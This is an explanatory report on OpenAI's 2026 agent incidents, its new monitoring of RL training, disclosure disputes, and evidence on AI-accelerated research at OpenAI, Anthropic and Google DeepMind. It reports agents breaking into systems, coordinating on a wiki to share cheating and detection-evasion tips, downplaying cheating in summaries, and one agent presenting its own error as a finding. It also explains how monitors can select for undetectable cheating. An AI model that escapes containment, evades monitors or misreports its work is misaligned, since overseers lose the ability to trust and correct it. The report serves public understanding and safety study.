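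The August limits look much better suited to reducing the risk from Astra than to slowing AI research as a whole. OpenAI was worried about what Astra might do, and the limits moved work from Astra to models it considered less dangerous. But for recursive self-improvement, slowing research may matter more, because agents based on an older model can still help build the next one.

The July shutdown, by contrast, hit a service that many projects shared. Their researchers could not avoid it simply by switching models, and total RL computing fell sharply. That fall makes the August figures harder to interpret. Astra's 59.2% drop came on top of the July fall, and the 2.3% figure compares the total with a level that the July restrictions may still have been holding down.

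Some of the 17.2% rise may also have been a recovery, since teams were resuming work under the new controls in early August. Other models might therefore have gained computing power even without the limits on Astra. OpenAI says only that the pattern is "consistent with substitution". Its figures cover a single week and only the RL workloads it analysed, so computing power could also have moved to or from other kinds of work. They also don't measure how much research the reallocated chips produced.

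OpenAI concluded that debates about the pace of AI should cover what companies do with computing power they can't use under new rules. For instance, a rule could require a lab to spend it on safety research. Altman said the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment and monitoring, but the published figures don't show how much of the 50 units went there.

### Closer monitoring and a divided risk team

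The slowdown brought lasting changes to how OpenAI's researchers work. All RL training and testing with tools now needs monitoring if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine its reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-severity alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. An hour is much better than a week, but fast agents can still do a lot in that time.

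This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Heath notes that the figure applies only to those models, not to everything OpenAI runs internally. If the monitors covered half of OpenAI's internal computing, for example, they would add 10% to the total.

Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, asked what happens to training when the monitors catch an agent cheating. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 attempts and the monitors catch 90. If OpenAI discards those 90 and continues training, the ten they missed still earn rewards, and training strengthens the kinds of cheating that the monitors can't detect. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that the company was trying to be careful about this but still had many details to work out.

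Astra has made the problem harder. OpenAI found in its evaluations that the model's chain of thought reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

The people who assessed such risks were also changing jobs. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) argues that no single team now has a view of all the risks, but also that risk assessors may do better work alongside the engineers who build the models.

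Under this arrangement, another group presumably judges whether the work of Weng's team has brought a model closer to the self-improvement threshold. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, now studies the implications of recursive self-improvement. It isn't clear whether he works with Weng.

### What OpenAI disclosed

Some of the first people to call for a fuller account knew OpenAI well. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, Weng's former cofounder at Thinking Machines Lab. Schulman wanted a detailed transcript, partly to find out whether the lead agent knew what its subagents were doing.

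On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published their own 91-page analysis. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that US law did not require OpenAI to reveal this much. METR praised OpenAI for providing about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and called this an excellent precedent.

But OpenAI gave the three outside researchers only six days and let them examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This left out most of the break-in at OpenAI itself, where agents had gained full control of a research cluster by 19 July. That part of the incident matters most for automated research, because a company cannot be sure what its agents are doing in research systems it cannot secure. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan (2026) for *OpenAI's AI agents secretly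 used a German wiki website* that groups such as METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access and so have a reason not to press too hard.

The criticism grew when another incident came to light. On 4 September, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters) reported that OpenAI agents had used a German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating and avoiding detection. Outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits, dating back to May. According to people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had known for weeks, and some staff who wanted a wider investigation had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

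OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It said the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in the report on that attack. It also said the episode was similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. OpenAI (2026) had written on 28 July that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. The wiki incident doesn't necessarily contradict that, since posting on a public wiki is much less serious than breaking into a company. But it was evidence that the agents' unauthorised cooperation extended beyond cybersecurity tests, and outsiders would have wanted to know that in August.

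On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman to list every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. He also asked why the company had released Astra so soon after the attack when it knew the model would be harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported the same day that independent researchers had found more websites where agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had acted without permission.

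OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour during training, testing and use. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that voluntary reporting was not enough and that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, within 15 days in most cases and two days in the worst. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when.

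## August to November 2026: what OpenAI measured and what Weng reported

On 6 September 2026, two days after Reuters reported on the German wiki, OpenAI published figures on how its researchers use AI agents. It called the figures preliminary and said it hoped other companies would publish theirs. It also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern by September.

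Most of the figures stop in July or mid-August, too early to reflect anything Weng did after her return. They describe the research her team was supposed to speed up. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, or 24.8 hours, for every workday of human labour. This is slightly more than one agent could provide by running day and night. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the humans' total working time.

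Running time measures effort. Three agents that each spend eight hours on the same bug add three agent-workdays, even if none of them finds it. An agent that gets stuck and keeps trying raises the figure. A better model that did the same work in half the time would lower it to 1.55.

To work out the agents' output, you would also need to know how fast they work, how much of their work is useful and how much time people spend directing and checking them. A rough formula for the useful work one person and their agents do in a day, in hours of human work, is

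output = (8 − c) + 24.8 × s × u

Here c is the number of hours the person spends managing the agents, s is the amount of human work an agent does in an hour, and u is the share of that work that is useful. OpenAI did not publish any of these, so the values below are invented.

| Agents' speed compared with a person (s) | Useful share (u) | Hours spent managing agents (c) | Output in hours | Compared with working alone |
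|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100% | 0 | 32.8 | 4.1 times |
| Twice as fast | 50% | 3 | 29.8 | 3.7 times |
| Same | 25% | 3 | 11.2 | 1.4 times |
| Half as fast | 25% | 4 | 7.1 | 0.9 times |

All four rows have 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, but they range from a fourfold gain to a small loss.

OpenAI's safety rating is a good reason to doubt the top row. If 3.1 agent-workdays were worth 3.1 days of skilled human work, every researcher would have had about three full-time assistants by mid-August. The High threshold for self-improvement requires the equivalent of only one very good assistant per researcher, yet in early September OpenAI rated its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, below High.

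Kahn nevertheless wrote in Fortune that the agents were producing more than three days of "research output" for every day the researchers worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly explains that the figure is total running time and doesn't measure human-equivalent productivity. The investor Tunguz compares it to paying for a second and third shift, and asks when those shifts will start to produce more than the first. OpenAI called the figure "effort", but also used it in *The work now within reach*, its essay on how better AI makes more work worth paying for, where readers could easily take it for a measure of productivity.

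### A few very heavy users

OpenAI also ranked its researchers by how much they used agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth.

These amounts use the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, so they are probably higher than what the computing cost the company. Over 250 working days, $600 a day adds up to $150,000 and $7,000 a day to $1.75 million. (Tunguz's figure of $2.5 million a year for a top researcher works only if the agents spend $7,000 on all 365 days.)

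With a gap this large, an average can be misleading. If one researcher used 22 agent-workdays and nine others used one each, the average would be 3.1, more than three times what each of the nine used.

The number of researchers running at least four agents at once has also been growing. OpenAI's count includes subagents, which an agent starts by itself. A researcher who starts one agent would count as running four if that agent then started three subagents.

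According to Willison's (2026) description of OpenAI's chart, the median researcher's spending reached about $150 a day by June, stayed near that level into July and then climbed steeply to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that it climbed because OpenAI's staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

That is plausible, but spending can jump for other reasons. If the new model cost more per token, spending would rise even if usage stayed the same. The climb also began around the time OpenAI shut down its container service and teams had to rebuild their workflows for more secure environments. Agents may have done some of that rebuilding. Spending on agents rose most steeply while a lot of reinforcement learning was stopped, which is a good reason not to treat spending as a measure of research progress.

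OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* measures Codex use in tokens, which avoids the problem of changing prices. Median use in the research department was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. Over the same period, median use rose 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. Part of the increase in research reflects a low starting point, because researchers used agents only modestly at the start of the year.

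In *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink uses these figures to argue that a leading lab could extend its lead. Its researchers can use new models before anyone else and have far more computing power to run them on, which could help them build the next model sooner. A university group that wanted to match OpenAI's median researcher would have to spend about $150,000 a year per person and would still be using older models.

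### More code and more experiments

OpenAI reports that its researchers are contributing code faster. It gives this little weight because the link between the amount of code and research progress is uncertain. Agents tend to write a lot of code, and some of it may be unnecessary.

The number of experiments is a slightly closer measure of research. In August 2026 the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Codex use rose along with it, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over the same period. With more chips, researchers would probably have run more experiments even without agents, and OpenAI hasn't separated the two effects.

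Dividing by active experimenters can also distort the trend. If ten people run ten experiments each and another ten run two each, the average is six. If the second group stops running experiments, the average rises to ten, although the total falls from 120 to 100. There is no sign that this happened at OpenAI, but a record average doesn't rule it out. A well-chosen experiment also counts the same as one that a researcher ran because an agent made it easy.

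OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks they can't do well take up more of the remaining time. If agents do a fraction f of the work k times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them on coding. If agents make the coding five times as fast, it takes eight hours and the whole project takes 68, which is about 1.5 times as fast. Making the coding ten times as fast saves only four more hours. By then, nearly all the time is spent on other work, such as choosing the experiment, waiting for it to run and deciding what the result means.

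OpenAI says computing power is another limit that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Agents can set up a hundred training runs in an afternoon, but the runs still need chips.

### What researchers ask agents to do

To find out which parts of research the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted their output using a classification by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. The classification divides AI research and development into six phases. The example in the table is an invented project to remove near-duplicate web pages from a model's training data.

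| Phase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources | Choose this project over a new model design |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Work out how to recognise a near-duplicate |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the filter and apply it |
| Run | Training, tests, hardware and serving models | Train one model on the filtered data and one on the original |
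| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployed systems and outside work | Find out whether the difference between the models is real |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Write up the result for other teams |

In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

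Researchers have good reasons to keep doing the planning themselves. They can test code within minutes, but may need months to find out whether a project was worth starting, and a bad choice can waste a lot of computing power. The small share seems to fit OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities.

But it is weak evidence for that, because OpenAI measured tokens, and plans are short. An agent might write a 2,000-token plan followed by two million tokens of code and logs. Planning would then be about 0.1% of its output even if the agent had made every important decision. The data also leaves out any planning people do in meetings or in their heads. To find out who makes the decisions, OpenAI would have to trace individual projects and record who proposed each change of direction.

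Some of the most convincing evidence that agents are replacing human work comes from technical support. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Kahn writes that several teams had stopped, but OpenAI mentions only one. Researchers also posted less in one of the main channels for technical questions, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead.

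This evidence concerns what people stopped doing, so an agent can't inflate it by running longer. People may also have asked fewer questions because the infrastructure became easier to use. Still, waiting half a day for a colleague to explain an error is a bottleneck, and agents seem to have shortened the wait.

### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI also had an AI system judge from the sessions whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a human would probably have taken, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July in several of the groups.

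The success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 50 succeed, 20 fail and 30 are unclear. The reported success rate would be 50 out of 70, or 71%, but the true rate could be from 50% to 80%. Unclear cases are probably more common in research than in ordinary programming, because people can disagree about the result of an experiment even when it runs perfectly.

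Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. If they stop delegating tasks they have learned agents do badly, the success rate rises even if the agents haven't improved. If they delegate harder tasks, the rate can understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI thinks its researchers are delegating more complex work. Sorting tasks by length partly corrects for these changes, but tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty.

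The use of an AI judge is another reason for doubt. Pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol had already shown that its summaries of its work sometimes played down its cheating. An AI judge should be fairly reliable when it can check an outcome directly, for instance by seeing whether a program runs, but it could count a faked result as a success if it relies on the agent's account. OpenAI acknowledges that success measures like this one are complex to develop and validate.

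Over the last six months of the data, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 70% of these tasks, for example, they succeeded without help at fewer than 35%. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of rescue work, and both count the same.

### Did OpenAI build its research intern?

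OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also set the goal, chose the measurements and announced the result.

In March, six months before it declared success, OpenAI was already talking about tasks that take a few days, so it did not invent an easier definition at the last minute.

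The definition is lenient, though, because it sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction people can give. A system that completed one three-day task in ten, with a researcher correcting it every few hours, would meet it. The intervention figure OpenAI highlights is for tasks of up to eight hours, while three working days would be 24 hours. Agents that often need help with a one-day task will probably need it more often over three days.

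OpenAI's claim is probably true as stated. Its agents can do some well-defined jobs that take researchers days, and the debugging results in the Astra system card are separate evidence of this. But this doesn't show that the agents are equivalent to a good human intern, whom a supervisor could leave alone with a project for a week. A stronger test would give agents and human interns the same multi-day research tasks, chosen in advance, and have outside researchers grade the results without knowing who produced them. It would also record how many hours of supervision each attempt took.

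A test like that would be even more useful for the next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" towards this goal, but outsiders can't check that claim until they know what the system has to do.

### Astra's rating, and the next model's

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated the new model below High for self-improvement three days before the company announced the intern. The rating and the announcement are compatible, because an assistant can be useful for well-defined tasks and still fall short of a very good mid-career engineer.

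Astra scored 78.05% on OpenAI's debugging test of 41 real research bugs, equivalent to solving 32 of them. GPT-5.5's median score in April was 50.5%. Such bugs waste time and computing power because an experiment with an undetected fault may have to run again. OpenAI regards debugging as a possible early sign of wider research ability, since it involves searching through a lot of information but doesn't require building anything new.

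The score was still below the level OpenAI associates with High. Astra also did well at writing kernels and was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI treats all its test results as lower bounds, because better prompts, longer runs or a different harness might bring out more ability.

The rating changed within eleven weeks. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and rated Astra High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Sol stayed below High. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks.

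If the new rating is right, GPT-6.2 Astra can help each OpenAI researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer could. This is a much stronger claim than the one about the intern, but it received less fanfare. The rating also triggers the framework's security requirements for models at that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the tests used to assess High self-improvement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also covers a section of the card on how self-improvement might lead to harm. The safeguards OpenAI described for Astra in September had focused on biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks.

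The September figures on daily use are in some ways more relevant to the High threshold than the system card's tests, but they lack a comparison group. OpenAI could get one by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others and comparing what the teams completed. It would have to accept slower work on some teams during those weeks, which may be hard to justify when it is competing with other companies.

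### Weng on working with agents

Weng spoke about this kind of work at the SGLang Summit in San Francisco on 12 and 13 November. SGLang is open-source software for running language models efficiently. The organiser's page, LMSYS's *SGLang Summit 2026* (2026), lists her as a "Member of Technical Staff" at OpenAI, a general title that doesn't show whether she leads a team. An earlier speaker list from LMSYS (2026) still listed her as a cofounder of Thinking Machines Lab, so she had probably agreed to speak before she changed jobs.

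She appeared with Christos Kozyrakis, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at Stanford. According to a Chinese report of their conversation, she described researchers directing groups of agents while writing and reading little code by hand. The aim was to shorten the research cycle, the time from an idea to a result that helps choose the next idea. She also talked about checking that agents had done what they claimed. Because the report is second-hand, it is more reliable on her themes than on her exact words.

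Weng's description of researchers directing groups of agents fits OpenAI's figures on how many people run several agents at once. It also resembles her July recommendation that people move up to the decisions where their judgement matters.

The length of the research cycle is a better target than most of what OpenAI measured, because a shorter cycle means that the coding, experiment and analysis together took less time. Agents can write twice as much code without producing a result any sooner. A team could still shorten its cycles by asking easier questions, so it would also need to look at what it learned from each one.

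The checks matter much more when people read little of the code. A programmer who reads only an agent's summary probably won't notice that the agent changed a test or trained a model on the questions used to evaluate it, which someone reading every line might catch. If an agent reports that a new training method raised a model's accuracy from 70% to 74%, a separate system could rerun the saved code and test the model on questions the agent never had access to. That would catch many false claims, but it would miss an experiment that was honestly reported but badly designed.

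Checking also takes time, which reduces the benefit of the shorter cycle. If a researcher's agents finish eight experiments a day and the researcher can properly check three, the backlog grows by five a day, and faster agents would make it grow faster. The researcher can slow the agents down, trust unchecked results, or hand some of the checking to AI.

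## Autumn 2026: is automated research speeding up AI progress?

A project can fall behind its agents when unchecked experiments pile up or when it has to wait for chips. How much agents speed up the whole project depends on how much of the work still relies on these slower steps.

If agents do 60 hours of a 100-hour project five times as fast, the project takes 52 hours, a speedup of about 1.9 times. Even with infinitely fast agents, the other 40 hours of work would remain, so the speedup cannot exceed 2.5 times.

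That cap rises as agents take over more of the work:

| Share of the work agents do | Speed-up if agents are 5 times as fast | Speed-up if agents are 50 times as fast | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 33.6 | 100 |

Making agents ten times faster hardly speeds up a project if they can do 60% of the work, but makes it seven times faster if they can do 99%. A lab could therefore see modest gains for a long time, then much larger ones once agents learned the last few tasks.

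The makeup of the remaining 40 hours also matters. If 25 of them are spent waiting for training runs and 15 choosing experiments and interpreting the results, agents that also did those 15 hours of work five times as fast would cut the whole project to 40 hours. However fast the agents became, the 25 hours of waiting would limit the overall speedup to a factor of four. Better judgement can also save computing power. An agent that recognised half of the runs as pointless and skipped them would cut the waiting to 12.5 hours and the whole project to 27.5, or 3.6 times as fast as at the start.

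### Working backwards from a doubling

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR does the calculation in reverse, asking how much faster researchers must be working if a lab's models are improving twice as fast.

Models improve because labs train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power for training keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Let s be the share of past progress that came from better methods, and m the factor by which they must now speed up. Then

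s × m + (1 − s) = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s

If methods used to supply half of the progress, they must now improve three times as fast, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

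rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra guesses that a lab that has been moving at double speed for several months needs roughly a tenfold boost to labour.

If experiments take up half of every project and can't be shortened, researchers who work ten times as fast finish projects only 1.8 times as fast, and no further increase in their speed would get them to 2. Under Cotra's square-root formula, the same researchers improve methods 3.2 times as fast, and there is no cap. The first calculation assumes that every project needs a fixed set of experiments, and Cotra's assumes that more thought can always make up for a shortage of chips. The truth is probably somewhere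 in between, and people who disagree about where will draw very different conclusions from the same increase in researchers' speed.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Cotra was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best outside evidence that AI is speeding up a lab's progress. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

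METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main measurement METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

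Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.4 is presumably the better estimate.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. METR has not published its reasons for the 80% figure. They matter because extra chips for experiments could also speed up research, even if training runs grew no faster.

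Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Bot Mutiny also reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

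The conclusion also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no change in the rate of progress before or after. He thinks the internal models rule this out. A single jump would be much weaker evidence of a feedback loop than a lasting change in speed, but outsiders cannot test the internal models needed to tell the two apart.

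METR did not find that Anthropic's AI could do research alone. AI was not yet independently making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

### What Anthropic said about itself

In a June essay on AI that builds itself, published before METR arrived, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, for the same reason that OpenAI gives little weight to its own code figures.

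The pace of progress itself is a better measure, and Anthropic was more cautious about it in public than in private. In the public version of an August report, it said that AI had sped up its research a lot, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

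The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already passed an early warning threshold, but agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

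Anthropic's staff have informally reported that its internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This is surprisingly close to Cotra's tenfold estimate but does not strongly support it. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at judging this kind of thing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

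### A steady trend at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. The lab attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment.

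At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He may have been talking about progress since October, or using the term loosely to include any use of AI to help build AI. The October finding deserves more weight than his remark because it rests on a measurement.

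But AI could be contributing even if the trend is steady. If ideas get harder to find, a lab has to put in more effort every year to keep its pace. Suppose that effort must grow by 50% a year and the lab increases its staff by only 20%. Progress would slow without AI, but AI that makes everyone 25% more productive would keep the trend steady (1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5). So Google DeepMind's result is evidence against a large acceleration there, but weaker evidence about how useful its agents are.

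The contrast with Anthropic is still hard to reconcile with the view that strong models speed up research wherever they are used. Anthropic's researchers may use them more or better. The two companies also measured progress with different indexes, and a difference between 1 and 1.4 would be much easier to explain than one between 1 and 1.9.

### Tasks with answers and tasks without

METR's other evidence comes from testing models directly. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts from how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simplified form,

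P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of under seven hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 had been about an hour. On coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

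The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, an untested possibility that would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

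Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes turned out to be hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Lengthening a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it can't explain the recent growth, because the best models passed 30 minutes long ago.

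METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though, and METR described the best recent work on evaluation design, from models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before.

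Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it gave models its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes five kinds of task, including graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch graded each result against the standards it sets for staff, so a score of 100% would mean it could hand the task over to a model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

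Hong and colleagues count every one of these tasks as a failure, because somebody would still have to find and fix the mistakes. A score of 65% therefore does not mean that the model saves 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An automated researcher that did this at OpenAI might lead a team to investigate an effect that didn't exist.

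The test is harder to pass than it looks, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. For example, it dropped a task on making basic charts after Fable 5.1 began to usually produce acceptable charts on the first try.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Models with similar scores on a single index can evidently differ widely in research ability, which is a reason for caution about AECI too.

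Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work undermines the most dramatic forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he calculates that, at 80% success, METR's trend implies a horizon 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts.

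The comparison is rough, because Naam derived the METR figures from models' scores on Epoch's index. Employees' requests are also vaguer than test tasks and depend on things an agent may not know. But an automated researcher would face the same difficulties, so the internal figures are more relevant to OpenAI's goal.

### A forecast moves to 2027

METR's estimate for Anthropic had its largest effect on forecasts. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that forecasts had barely changed at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. By 10 November, five days after METR's report, all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly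 the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if those humans were the best in the world. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

They start from METR's figures. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone speeds it up by 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. (Simply adding 80% of the extra speed gives 1.8.) They then extend several trends:

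| What the method extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing research speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
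| The group's full model, fitted to a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates support one another less than they seem to, because most of the methods rely on Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it. A mistake in either would move several dates at once.

It is also odd that Lifland and colleagues respond to the estimated 1.7-fold AI speed-up mostly by revising their model, when the measurement could be wrong instead. Less than three months earlier, in even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November was less than 4%. Someone who trusted the model more would be slower to believe the 1.7 figure. If the true acceleration were METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same calculation would give an AI speed-up of only 1.3, the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected for the year.

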